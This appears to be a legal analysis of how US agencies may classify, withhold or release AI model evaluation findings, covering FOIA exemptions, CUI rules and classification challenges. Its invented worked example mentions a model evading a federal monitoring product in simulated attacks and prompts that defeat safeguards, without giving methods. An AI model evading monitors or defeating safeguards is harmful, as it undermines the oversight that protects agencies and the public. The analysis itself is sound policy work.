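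ISOO illustrates the rule with an imaginary widget whose weight and height are each unclassified but are Secret together. Every other combination of facts about the widget is unclassified. Under § 2001.24(g), the document has to explain this and give clear instructions about when the portions form a classified compilation. Each paragraph keeps its (U) marking, and staff can share it on its own. An official who writes only that "this report is sensitive as a whole" has not identified an association or relationship.

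An analyst cannot decide alone that a table has become secret. If the combined items reveal something that no classification guide covers, § 2001.13(c) requires staff to refer it to an original classification authority. In late November 2026, ISOO's *Classified National Security Information (CNSI) Guidance* still listed a 2017 notice on when such a referral is necessary. The notice also extended the idea of classification by combination to items already classified, so two Confidential facts can together make a document Secret.

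One court has accepted this argument for records that look rather like a table of model scores. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the Army had rated the resources of each of its major combat units, and each rating was unclassified by itself. The court let the Army withhold the full set because a reader could use it to work out the combat potential of all the forces available to defend the country.

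The comparison helps the government less than it first appears to. The Army's ratings described the country's own defenses, and together they revealed a military fact. The scores of several commercial models together reveal a ranking, and CAISI published one in its report on GLM-5.2. An official would have to find something in the table that a ranking does not give away. These hypothetical tables show the difference:

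| Table | Could an official classify it as a compilation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of six released models on a public benchmark | No | Anyone can run the benchmark and rank the models |
| The same scores, with a column showing which models the government treats as covered | Probably, if the threshold is properly classified | If 58 is not covered and 61 is, the threshold lies between them |
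| Results of six models against 12 security products that federal agencies use | Probably | The full table could show an attack that none of the products stops |
| One company's scores over two years | Probably not | It shows a rate of progress much like the estimates already in print |

The agency can protect the threshold in the second table by removing one column, so it is hard to argue that the scores are inseparable from the secret. A FOIA requester should get the scores unless another exemption applies.

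### How long secrecy lasts

Officials choose a declassification date or event within ten years if they can. If they can't, they use ten years by default or, failing that, a period of up to 25 years (section 1.5 of the order and § 2001.12 of the regulations). An event must be "reasonably definite and foreseeable" (§ 2001.21(a)(4)). According to ISOO's summary of a 2018 notice, an official who uses an event should also include a date, which may not lengthen the approved period. For an unrepaired software flaw, an official might write "release of the manufacturer's repair, or June 30, 2027, whichever comes first".

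The date ends the secrecy even if the event never happens, but that could be too early. If the manufacturer is late, an original classification authority can act before June 30 to extend the period, up to 25 years from the creation of the record. The information must still meet the order's standards, and the official must make reasonable attempts to notify everyone known to hold it. If nobody acts in time, the information is declassified automatically.

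The release of a patch is the best declassification event for most cyber findings because anyone can check whether it has happened. An official could reasonably add a fixed period, such as 60 days, for organisations that install patches late. "When most hospitals have installed the patch" would be too vague unless someone is counting how many have done so.

A model's withdrawal is a suitable event for declassifying a finding about how to get past its safeguards, provided that the company runs the model only on its own computers. Anyone who has downloaded the model will still have it after the company withdraws it. A trick that worked on the old model may also work on its successor, so the official should test it on the successor before choosing this event.

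A third possible event is that models anyone can download gain the same ability. This would suit a finding that is secret because it shows what only a few restricted models can do. The official needs to define the event as a score on a named test, since people could argue for years about when a capability is "widely available".

A capability found in a restricted model could soon appear in one the public can download. In April 2026 the restricted Mythos Preview became the first model known to have finished "The Last Ones", and by July the downloadable Kimi K3 had finished it too, though less reliably. If an official had classified the April result for the default ten years, the classification would have lasted until 2036.

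Ten years is also very long given how quickly AI models are improving at cyber-offence. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows nearly sixfold in a year. Even if progress slows a lot, a score from 2026 will probably be of only historical interest by 2029.

Some findings remain dangerous long after the model that produced them is out of use. Utilities may run the same industrial controllers for decades, and a manufacturer that has gone out of business will not fix their flaws. An explanation of how to get past a difficult step in growing a virus could be just as useful to an attacker in ten years, because the biology can't be patched. For these findings the default classification period is reasonable, and an official might justify a longer one.

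Staff can lengthen secrecy without meaning to. A derivative document based on several sources takes the longest classification period among them, so a report that combines a five-month secret with a 25-year one gets a "Declassify On" date 25 years away. If a source has no declassification date, § 2001.22(e)(1) requires the person copying from it to use a date 25 years after the source's own date. A reviewer who finds a 25-year date on an AI finding should check whether someone chose that date for the finding or these rules produced it.

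### Exceptions to the 25-year limit

Section 3.3(a) of the order automatically declassifies records of permanent historical value at the end of the year in which they turn 25. An agency head can ask the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel to exempt a record on nine grounds. Two could cover AI findings: information that would assist the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction, and information that would reveal current vulnerabilities of systems or infrastructure relating to national security. An exempt record can generally stay classified for up to 50 years, or longer with further approval.

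If the panel agrees in advance, an agency can write an approved exemption into a classification guide instead of waiting until a record is almost 25 years old. A new record can then be secret for up to 50 years from its creation (ISOO, 2025). An analyst with such a guide could mark a transcript from 2027 as secret until 2077. In August 2026, ISOO issued a new list of the exemptions the panel has approved, so a reviewer can check whether an agency has the one it cites.

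Agencies can use the 75-year exception for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction without the panel's approval. It is worded more narrowly than the 50-year exemption, since a transcript can help someone make a weapon without revealing a key concept of its design.

Nuclear findings have the strictest rule. Under § 2001.24(h), no document that contains Restricted Data may be automatically declassified until the Energy Department removes that designation. One paragraph about the design of a warhead would therefore prevent automatic declassification of the entire evaluation report. Under the same provision, staff should avoid mixing Restricted Data with other classified information where they can, so the results of testing an AI model's nuclear capabilities should go in a separate document.

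### A worked example

The following report is invented, including its agency, company, model and numbers. The agency finished it on March 1, 2027, after the company had released the model to the public. For each entry marked "classify" in the table, we assume that an official with the authority to classify has made the decision and can describe the damage disclosure could cause.

| Finding | Verdict | Ground | When secrecy ends | Sentence the agency could publish |
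|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model found 14 unknown software flaws, of which manufacturers have repaired 9 | Unclassified | The totals do not identify any product | Not applicable | "The model found 14 new flaws, and manufacturers have repaired nine." |
| 2. Details of the 5 unrepaired flaws, 4 in hospital and power-grid software and 1 in a video game | Classify the first 4 | Section 1.4(g): attackers could use them now | For each flaw, 60 days after its repair, or March 1, 2028 if earlier | "Five flaws await repair, and we have told the manufacturers." |
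| 3. With safeguards off, the model completed a simulated network attack in 6 of 10 runs | Unclassified | The simulation and similar results are already public | Not applicable | "The model completed the attack in six of ten runs, with no human defenders present." |
| 4. In 4 of those 6 runs, it evaded a monitoring product that federal agencies use | Classify the method and the product's name | Section 1.4(g): shows what agencies cannot detect | When the maker corrects the weakness, or September 1, 2027 if earlier | "In four successful runs, the model evaded security software." |
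| 5. In a harmless laboratory exercise, 18 of 40 novices succeeded with the model (45%) and 12 of 40 without it (30%) | Unclassified | The numbers do not teach anyone a method | Not applicable | "More novices succeeded with the model, 45% against 30%, but this could be chance." |
| 6. A transcript shows how to get past one step that is also needed to make a biological weapon | Classify | Section 1.4(h): saves an attacker failed attempts | March 1, 2037, since no event fits | "The model gave useful help with one difficult laboratory step." |
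| 7. With safeguards on, the model answered 19 of 50 harmful requests | Unclassified | Lost sales are not damage to national security | Not applicable | "The model answered 19 of 50 harmful requests." |
| 8. The 3 prompts that most reliably defeated the safeguards | Probably classify | Section 1.4(g), if they unlock seriously dangerous help | When the company blocks all three or withdraws the model, or September 1, 2027 if earlier | "We gave the company three prompts that defeat its safeguards." |
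| 9. Testing began 5 days before release, when the agency had planned 30 | Unclassified | Describes no capability, and section 1.7(a) forbids hiding error or embarrassment | Not applicable | "We began testing five days before release instead of the planned 30." |
| 10. Scores of 6 models, with a column showing which are covered | Classify the combination and release the scores | Section 1.7(e): together they reveal the threshold | When the government replaces the threshold, or March 1, 2028 if earlier | "The model had the second-highest score of the six." |

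The ninth finding shows that the agency's testers had only five days, which gives hospitals using the model a reason to trust the other results less. The agency might object to publishing it because adversaries would also learn this, but it is hard to see how they could use the information now that the testing is over and the model is on sale.

The eighth finding is the hardest to decide. The prompts defeat a private company's safeguards, and a government lawyer would have to show that this vulnerability relates to national security. That is plausible if the prompts make the model write attacks on power stations, but an official could not classify prompts that only make it insult people.

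Someone should also read the ten sentences together before publishing them. The sentence about the fourth finding refers only to "security software" because public contract records may show which products the agencies buy, and a more exact phrase could let a reader identify the product. This check could also show that a sentence should be made less detailed, which is better than withholding it.

The agency should put the laboratory transcript and the cyber findings in separate addenda. If they shared one, the transcript's 2037 declassification date would probably apply to everything in it, and an attack on software repaired in 2027 would stay secret for ten years unless someone noticed. With separate addenda, only the transcript would still be classified after March 1, 2028, unless an official extended one of the other dates.

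An official cannot classify the flaw in the video game, because it is unrelated to national security, but publishing the details before the manufacturer fixes it would put players' computers at risk. The agency would need a legal ground other than classification to withhold those details from a FOIA requester.

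## Withholding findings without classifying them

An agency can keep a finding from the public without classifying it by choosing not to publish it. The limits in Executive Order 13526 then do not apply, so the officials who withhold it need no classification authority and do not have to describe any damage to national security.

An agency that does not classify a report cannot use Exemption 1 to refuse a FOIA request for it, and staff who reveal the report are not revealing classified information. To withhold the report, the agency has to rely on another exemption, and each of the others covers only some kinds of finding.

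### The instruction to CAISI

All reporting on the June 2026 instruction to CAISI suggests that it was an order not to publish. The first sentence of the article carried by Hindustan Times states that officials "asked" the unit to stop issuing public reports, and the next states that they "told" it to. Neither sentence mentions a classification level, a section 1.4 category or a declassification date. Officials may have classified some assessments separately without anyone reporting it. If they did not, the assessments CAISI held back remained unclassified.

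The difference affects how much the officials' motives matter. According to the article's unnamed sources, some in the administration saw the halt as a sign that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation. An official who classified a harmless report to win a dispute between agencies would break section 1.7(a), but stopping its publication for the same reason without classifying it would not break that section.

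Cairncross probably could not give CAISI a binding order. The law that created his office gives him a mainly advisory and coordinating role and leaves department heads their own powers. But the Secretary of Commerce or the director of NIST could have adopted the instruction, and anyone challenging the halt should ask whether either did so in writing. By November the head of NIST was also CAISI's acting director, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News, so one person could halt publication at both NIST and CAISI.

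The statutes on NIST's work do little to force publication. A law passed at the start of 2021 directs NIST to advance standards and methods for AI and lets it support research on measurement, but does not require a report on any particular model. Another statute requires agencies to send unclassified results of federally funded research to the National Technical Information Service, which distributes technical reports. That duty applies only to information that would otherwise be available to the public, so it doesn't cover a report officials have decided to withhold. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges may compel an agency to act only when the law requires a discrete action, so a lawsuit demanding that CAISI resume publishing would probably fail.

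Scientific integrity policies are more directly relevant but harder to enforce. In 2007 Congress told the White House science office to issue principles that would encourage federal scientists to share their results and prevent the suppression of research findings. President Trump's order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025) directs agencies to publish the data, analyses and conclusions behind scientific information that is likely to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. A comparison of AI models that hospitals and banks might buy could easily qualify. But the agency head decides what qualifies, the order makes exceptions for national security and confidential business information, and it gives nobody a right to sue. An employee could still cite the order in a complaint to the department's inspector general.

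Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, argued that such decisions "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye", according to the AP story as published by the Argentine newspaper La Nación. His demand is reasonable, but the law mostly lets officials ignore it until someone files a request.

FOIA has more force, because an instruction not to publish is not one of its nine exemptions. If CAISI has a finished assessment, anyone can request it, and the agency must either release it or show that an exemption applies. Once the agency has released a record and received three requests for it, it must also post the record online, so requesters could bring about the publication that officials had stopped. But FOIA does not require an agency to create records. If the halt led staff to stop writing reports, a requester could get only existing logs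 and score files.

### What an employee may still disclose

Federal law also limits an agency's power to silence its staff. Under 5 U.S.C. § 2302(b)(13), an agency may not enforce a nondisclosure policy or agreement that lacks a prescribed statement that employees keep their rights to communicate with Congress and report wrongdoing. If a manager emailed CAISI's staff, "Do not discuss test results with anyone outside the building," the agency could not lawfully enforce that instruction without the statement. An instruction only to stop posting reports on the website is less likely to count as a nondisclosure policy.

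The same section protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They may go to a journalist unless a law specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy in the interest of national defense or foreign affairs. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, was fired for telling a reporter that the government was cancelling protection on some overnight flights, which broke his agency's rules on sensitive security information. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that those rules did not make his disclosure one prohibited by law, because "law" here means a statute and does not include an agency's regulations.

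A CAISI employee who revealed an unclassified finding about an imminent danger could make a similar argument. If the finding were classified, the employee would lose this protection for telling the press, which is one reason it matters to staff whether a finding is classified or only withheld. A 2012 amendment also protects employees who disclose the suppression of research or technical information, if they reasonably believe that it is causing illegality, gross mismanagement or a serious danger to the public. The amendment does not protect an employee who just thinks a report deserves more readers, and none of these provisions cover NSA employees.

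### Controlled unclassified information

Staff can mark some unclassified findings as controlled unclassified information (CUI), which restricts how people handle and share them. Under 32 CFR Part 2002, a law, regulation or government-wide policy must require or permit control of the information, and the information must fit a category in a public registry that the Information Security Oversight Office maintains. The categories include proprietary business information and information system vulnerabilities. These could cover the details of an unreleased model or an unpatched flaw, but no category seems to cover AI test scores as such.

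Part 2002 also bars agencies from using a CUI marking to hide lawbreaking, negligence, incompetence or anything else discreditable that would embarrass a person, an agency, the government or its partners (§ 2002.20(a)(6)). They may use the marking only to follow the law or policy that authorises the control.

This ban is broader than section 1.7(a) of Executive Order 13526 because it explicitly covers negligence, and because the word "partners" could include an AI company that has a testing agreement with the government. It does not mention restraining competition, but marking a bad score to help a company's sales would still break the rule against other purposes.

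The CUI rules also bar an agency from imposing handling restrictions on CUI in an agreement beyond those the program allows. A nondisclosure term in a testing agreement could therefore be open to challenge if the agency used it to put extra controls on the government's own CUI. A company can still ask for protection of its own secrets.

An agency should remove the controls as soon as practicable once information no longer needs them, and where feasible it must set a date or event for removal in advance. For a software flaw, the release of a patch would be a suitable event, as it is for classification. Removing the controls does not authorise publication, so the agency could still leave the finding on its internal servers.

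Only people already authorised to hold the information have a right to use the internal process for challenging a marking. They can do so anonymously, the agency must protect them from retribution, and a dispute can go to the Information Security Oversight Office and eventually to the president. An outsider can file a FOIA request instead. Under § 2002.44, the agency must then decide based on the record's content and FOIA's exemptions, and it cannot refuse the request just because the record is marked CUI.

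Agencies have had trouble following these rules. In 2023 the Defense Department's inspector general published an audit requested by the Senate Armed Services Committee, which was concerned that officials were using CUI to avoid oversight. ClearanceJobs' *Inspector General Finds CUI Practices Lacking at DoD* (2023) reports that the auditors found inconsistent and ineffective procedures, which they attributed to bureaucratic mistakes rather than bad faith. The department and the National Archives disagreed about whether members of the legislative branch counted as federal officials. A wrong marking on an AI finding is therefore weak evidence of concealment.

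### Exemption 3 and the 2015 cyber information-sharing law

Exemption 3 lets an agency withhold information that another statute protects. That statute must require withholding and leave the agency no discretion, set criteria for withholding, or identify the types of information to withhold. A statute passed after October 2009 must also cite Exemption 3. Under *CIA v. Sims* (1985), judges ask whether the statute qualifies and whether the information falls within it. They consider whether disclosure would cause harm only if the statute makes that part of the test.

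The National Security Agency Act of 1959 may be the most powerful of these statutes for withholding AI findings. Under section 6, no law requires disclosure of the NSA's organisation, its functions or any information about its activities. If the benchmarking process under Executive Order 14409 produced an unclassified score, the NSA could still rely on section 6 to withhold it. In *Founding Church of Scientology v. NSA* (1979), a federal appeals court warned against reading "activities" too broadly, but courts have usually accepted the agency's claims under the section. Section 6 would not cover a CAISI score that revealed nothing about the NSA's work.

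The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires federal agencies to withhold from the public, "without discretion", any "cyber threat indicator" or defensive measure that a company shares with the federal government under the Act (US Code, Title 6, § 1504). Agencies may use this information only for listed purposes, such as fixing a vulnerability or preventing a specific threat of death, and generally may not use it to regulate the company.

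An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify a threat, including a security vulnerability or a method of exploiting one. If a company's AI model found an unpatched flaw in hospital software and the company reported it to the clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 created, the details would almost certainly qualify as an indicator. A report that the same model completed 17 steps of a simulated attack probably would not, because it does not identify any vulnerability. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically address AI, so borderline cases depend on general wording that Congress wrote for other technology.

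The Act also protects only information that someone outside the federal government shared with it, so this exemption does not cover a flaw that CAISI's own staff discover during a test. Sending the discovery to the manufacturer would not change that, although any analysis the manufacturer sent back might qualify.

The Act was originally due to expire on September 30, 2025. Congress let it lapse during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026 (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). In February 2026 Congress renewed it until September 30 of that year and made the renewal retroactive to the original expiry date (the law firm Wiley, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, where "CISA" means the Act, not the cyber agency). The next stopgap spending bill extended it to December 11, 2026 (Defense One, *Stopgap funding bill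 temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

The Act was still in force in early November. The House had passed a defense bill that would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version (MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). Industry groups told House leaders in July that the administration had made clear that its Treasury-led clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, depends on the Act's protections.

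If the Act expired, it would still protect information that the government had already obtained under it from requesters, according to the text in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019). It would protect information that companies share during a gap only if Congress again made the renewal retroactive. A reviewer should therefore check when a company shared the information, as well as whether the Act is in force today. A 2002 law with no expiry date separately protects some information about critical infrastructure that companies voluntarily give to the Department of Homeland Security.

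### Exemption 4 and what companies tell the government

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person, including a company. For decades, courts usually asked whether disclosure would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

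A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country received in food stamps. The Court voted six to three to let the department withhold the figures. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether such a promise is always necessary. Justice Breyer, writing for the other three, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

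The new test helps AI companies considerably. A developer can usually show that it keeps an unreleased model's design, launch date and internal test results private, and the testing agreements are likely to include a promise of confidentiality. A result the company has already published in a system card is no longer private, but an agency could still withhold the transcripts behind it if the company kept them secret.

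The government's own results are harder to fit within the exemption. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Reserve had generated the details of its emergency loans itself rather than obtaining them from the banks that borrowed the money. A score is similar, since CAISI's staff produce it by running the test. A company could reply that the score reveals something about a model to which it gave the government confidential access. This argument is stronger for an unreleased model than for one that any customer can test.

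Congress has partly closed this gap for cooperative research and development agreements between federal laboratories and outside partners. Under 15 U.S.C. § 3710a(c)(7), the laboratory may protect results for up to five years, including by exempting them from FOIA, if they would have counted as confidential business information had the partner supplied them. If CAISI tested a model under such an agreement, its director at NIST might therefore be able to withhold even a score that CAISI generated itself.

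An agency that relies on this power should have to produce the agreement. A promise to cooperate on testing may not qualify, and it is unclear whether CAISI's agreements with the leading AI companies do. Cooperation can also produce public findings. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 questions developed with CAISI about chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models and disclosed that the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. It also reports that the test data was "held out" so that developers could not train their models on it.

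### Exemption 5 and drafts, advice and final policy

Exemption 5 protects communications within and between agencies that the government could withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit. It is most often used to protect deliberations, meaning the advice and opinions officials exchange before making a decision. A memo in which an analyst argues that CAISI should delay a report would normally qualify. Purely factual material usually does not, so the agency would have to separate a table of scores from an argument about what to do with them.

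An agency may be able to withhold a halted report because it never got past the draft stage. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court let agencies withhold draft opinions about a rule's effects on endangered species, even though the agencies never finished those drafts. Justice Barrett wrote that a document does not become final just because nothing comes after it. The test is whether the agency treated the document as its settled view.

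An official who stopped a report before anyone had approved it could thus help make its analysis exempt from FOIA. But the Court also warned that an agency may not hide a final decision by calling it a draft. If the director had approved an assessment and it only had to be posted on the website, it was probably final. A requester should ask for the approval records and, separately, for the scores and logs, which are factual even if the report containing them is a draft.

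Final policy gets much less protection. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court distinguished advice that precedes a decision from documents that explain or put into effect a policy an agency has adopted. The public has a strong interest in knowing the rules officials apply, and releasing them does not expose the earlier debate. For example, a memo proposing that the government treat a model as "covered" above a certain score would be advice, but the rule the agencies then adopted would be final policy. Another exemption might still protect the score.

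*Center for Effective Government v. U.S. Department of State* (2013) applied similar reasoning to a presidential directive. President Obama had signed the directive, on global development, in 2010, and the White House released a summary but not the text. The directive was unclassified, but the government argued that the privilege for presidential communications protected it. Judge Ellen Segal Huvelle read it privately and ordered its release because it had circulated widely among agencies for them to carry out and did not reveal the president's deliberations. She criticised the government's position as a form of "secret law".

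That was a trial judge's decision, which other courts need not follow, and the directive concerned foreign aid, not cyber-offence. Still, the decision helps anyone seeking an unclassified final document that officials have distributed to carry out a policy. Such a document can contain information that another exemption protects, so Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, was too confident when he called the AI review framework a "textbook" public record in August 2026 (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in the lawsuit over the framework, states that Executive Order 14409 calls for classifying only the benchmarking method.

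### The foreseeable-harm requirement

Since 2016, an agency has been allowed to withhold information that fits a Freedom of Information Act exemption only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if a law prohibits disclosure (5 U.S.C. § 552(a)(8)).

This requirement is most demanding for Exemption 5. In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), a federal appeals court required a "focused and concrete demonstration" of how releasing the particular material would impede the agency's deliberations. The court did not accept a standard statement that disclosure might discourage frank advice. CAISI would have to explain, for example, why releasing a reviewer's comments on a scoring method would make reviewers less candid next time, and it could not rely on embarrassment about the score, which Exemption 5 does not protect against.

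Congress left Exemption 3 out of the foreseeable-harm requirement, so an agency can withhold a protected cyber threat indicator without predicting any harm from its release. It is less clear whether an agency must show harm under Exemption 4. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), an appeals court applied the requirement and looked for harm to the commercial or financial interests of the company that submitted the information. But the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, forbids federal employees to disclose much confidential business information without legal authority, so an agency can argue that the law prohibits disclosure and that it need not show harm. If courts accept this argument, an agency would find it much easier to withhold a company's test results than an official's comments on them.

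### Comparing the grounds

| Ground | Who decides | What harm the agency must show | How long it lasts | Does motive matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to publish | The agency's leaders | None | Until they change their minds or a requester obtains the record | Rarely in law, though integrity policies discourage suppression |
| CUI marking | Staff, using a category in the registry | None beyond what the underlying law requires | Until the agency removes the controls | Yes; marking to hide negligence or embarrassment is forbidden |
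| Exemption 3 | The agency, applying Congress's rule | Usually none | As long as the statute protects the information | No |
| Exemption 4 | The agency, usually after hearing from the company | Confidentiality, and perhaps commercial harm | While the information stays confidential | No |
| Cooperative research results | The laboratory's director | The result would be confidential if the partner had supplied it | Up to five years | No |
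| Exemption 5, for deliberations | The agency | Specific harm to its decision-making | Until the record is 25 years old | Occasionally, if the record shows serious government misconduct |
| Classification | An official with original authority, or staff applying that official's decision | Damage to national security | Usually up to 10 years, and sometimes 25 or more | Yes, under section 1.7(a) |

In a FOIA case, a judge can order an agency to release a record if no exemption applies. But until someone requests the record, not publishing it is the easiest option for officials, who need neither a written reason nor an end date. An agency that wants to avoid scrutiny therefore has some incentive not to classify a harmless but embarrassing finding, because classifying it would document who made the decision and subject that decision to the ban on classifying for improper purposes.

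Some findings may be dangerous to release yet fit none of these grounds. If CAISI's own staff found the unpatched video-game flaw from the worked example, which no official can classify, the 2015 Act would not protect it, because no company shared it with the government. The protection for advice would not apply either, because a description of the flaw is factual material. The cooperative-research rule might cover it if the test took place under a suitable agreement.

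Agencies once had a broader option in Exemption 2, which concerns internal personnel rules. They used it to withhold records that could help people get around the law or endanger security. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about maps showing the possible effects of explosions at a naval base in Washington State, the Supreme Court ended that practice. The Court suggested that the government could classify such information, use another exemption or ask Congress for a new law. The video game's manufacturer might repair the flaw before the agency finishes processing a request, but the agency cannot lawfully delay its answer just to give the manufacturer more time.

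## Challenging a classification inside the government and through Congress

Once an official has classified a finding, the ways to object depend on whether the objector is allowed to read it. Staff with access can file a formal challenge. Anyone else can request a declassification review, even without knowing exactly what the record contains. Both routes can end at the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials who can overrule an agency. The main routes are:

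| Route | Who may use it | What to file | Time limits | Who decides | What it can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal challenge | People with authorised access to the finding | A written question about its classification | 120 days for the agency's answer, 90 for an internal appeal | The agency, then the panel | Declassification, a lower level or better portion marking |
| Mandatory declassification review | The public, with limits at intelligence agencies | A request that identifies the record | One year for the agency's answer, 180 days for an internal appeal | The agency, then the panel | Declassification, and release unless another law allows withholding |
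| Complaint to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) | Anyone | A description of the violation | None | The office's director | An instruction to declassify |
| Whistleblower complaint | Government employees and some contractors | A report to an inspector general or another authorised recipient | Depends on the statute | The recipient | An investigation, and sometimes notice to Congress |
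| Request to the Public Interest Declassification Board | A congressional committee with jurisdiction, or one of its members | A request about particular records | No fixed deadline | The president, on the board's advice | Declassification |

### Formal challenges by people with access

Section 1.8 of Obama's order encourages "authorized holders" of information to challenge its classification if they believe in good faith that it is wrong. Authorized holders have been found eligible for access, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need the information for government work. They don't have to work for the agency that classified the information, and they can also argue that an unclassified finding should be classified.

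Suppose a cleared CAISI analyst reads an NSA assessment and finds a paragraph marked Secret that gives only a model's score on a public benchmark. She can start by asking the NSA about it informally. ISOO wants agencies to encourage such inquiries because they reduce the number of formal disputes. If that fails, she can write to an NSA official with original classification authority. Her letter can be very short. The Transportation Department's rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification challenges* (2016), requires a challenger only to question why information is or is not classified, or why it is classified at a certain level. Her challenge would still be stronger if she explained that anyone can run the benchmark, because that bears directly on whether disclosing the score could damage national security.

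The agency has 60 days either to answer the challenge or to acknowledge it and give a date for its answer, according to the National Archives' *Classification Challenges*. The analyst can take the challenge to the panel if the agency denies it, does not respond within 120 days, or leaves an internal appeal unanswered for 90 days. Agencies must handle challenges separately from FOIA requests, so a challenge does not have to wait in the FOIA queue, which may be very long.

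The panel has one member each from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor's staff. The CIA can add a temporary voting member when a case concerns its information. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which has a vote, but the analyst's department, Commerce, would have none in her dispute. The panel can reverse an agency by a majority vote of the members present, and the agency's head then has 60 days to appeal to the president (Code of Federal Regulations (2016)). The information stays classified while the president considers the appeal.

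The panel will not take a case that is before a federal court, or one that a court or the panel has reviewed in the past two years. Section 1.8 also excludes documents that someone has to submit for review before publication, such as a former official's memoir.

Few challenges get as far as the panel. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) records only one that did, from an authorised holder at the NSA. The panel upheld the classification but told the NSA to mark the information in finer detail. Someone challenging the classification of an AI evaluation might accept a similar result, since it could allow the scores and the description of the method to be released while the exploit stayed secret.

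The order requires agencies to protect people who challenge classifications from retribution. Under a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (1997), Justice Department employees are to report retaliation to the inspector general or the department's Office of Professional Responsibility. But the order creates no enforceable rights, so someone who loses a job or a clearance over a challenge has to rely on whistleblower statutes. Those statutes may not cover a letter arguing that a score should be Confidential instead of Secret.

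### Whether AI companies' employees can file a challenge

A cleared employee of an AI company can probably challenge the classification of a finding under section 1.8 if the government has given that person authorised access to it, because the order does not limit challenges to government staff. A chief executive who has only heard that the company's model did badly could not file a challenge, because the right belongs to the person with access.

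Companies with classified contracts have a second way to challenge a classification under Part 117 of Title 32, the rules for cleared contractors. They raise the problem with the contracting agency, follow up with a written challenge if necessary, and can eventually go to the panel. A company that has only joined the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 may have no such contract, so its employees would have to rely on section 1.8. Neither kind of company may remove the marking from its own copy, because the Code of Federal Regulations reserves original classification decisions for authorised government officials.

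Timing is a bigger problem than eligibility. The framework gives the government early access to a model for up to 30 days, but an agency has at least 60 days to answer a challenge. An employee who challenges the classification of a finding made before release will probably get an answer after the company has decided whether to release the model. The company may also hesitate to annoy officials whose cooperation it needs for the next model. The rules against retaliation offer little help if officials simply respond to the company more slowly.

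A company can challenge a finding's classification in good faith even if it has a commercial reason for wanting the finding released. If the finding came from the company's own tests, the employee bringing the challenge should first argue that the government never had the authority to classify the information.

### Declassification reviews for the public

Under section 3.5 of the order, an agency must review a classified record for declassification when someone requests a review and describes the record well enough for staff to find it with reasonable effort. A request for "all secret AI evaluations" would be too vague, but one for an agency's final assessment of a named model, with an approximate date, has a better chance. The agency must declassify whatever no longer meets the order's standards and release it, unless another law allows withholding. For example, the NSA could declassify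 an evaluation score but still withhold it under the statute that protects the NSA's activities.

Several exceptions could affect AI findings:

- Only US citizens and permanent residents can file a request with an intelligence agency. The NSA is one, so an AI company could not file there in its own name, but an American employee could file personally.
- Information that the current president's White House staff originated is exempt. The exemption doesn't cover an assessment merely because an agency sent the White House a copy.
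- An agency need not review information that is the subject of pending litigation, or repeat a review it carried out in the past two years. For a cyber score, two years is long enough for the case for secrecy to disappear.
- If the existence of a record is itself classified, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny it. The panel upheld two such refusals by the CIA in 2026, according to ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)*.

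An agency will make a requester choose between declassification review and a FOIA request for the same record. A FOIA requester can sue, so FOIA is the better choice for someone who expects to need a judge. In declassification review, a panel can read the record and make its own judgement, but the order leaves the decision to the panel's discretion unless the president changes it.

The timetable is very slow for AI. A requester can go to the panel after a final denial, after a year without an initial decision, or after 180 days without an answer to an internal appeal. Under a notice that ISOO (2026) issued on August 17, the panel may send an unanswered request back to the agency, which then gets another year, plus 30 days for notification. A requester could therefore wait more than two years without getting a first decision. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024), an article on the appeals process,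 says agencies rarely respond within the first year.

A successful appeal can help other people, though. Agencies must change their classification guides to reflect the panel's decisions, and the same notice states that a secrecy period set in a guide does not bind the panel. If the panel declassified one model's score on a public benchmark, people seeking similar scores could cite the decision, and agencies would have to consider it.

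### What the appeals figures show

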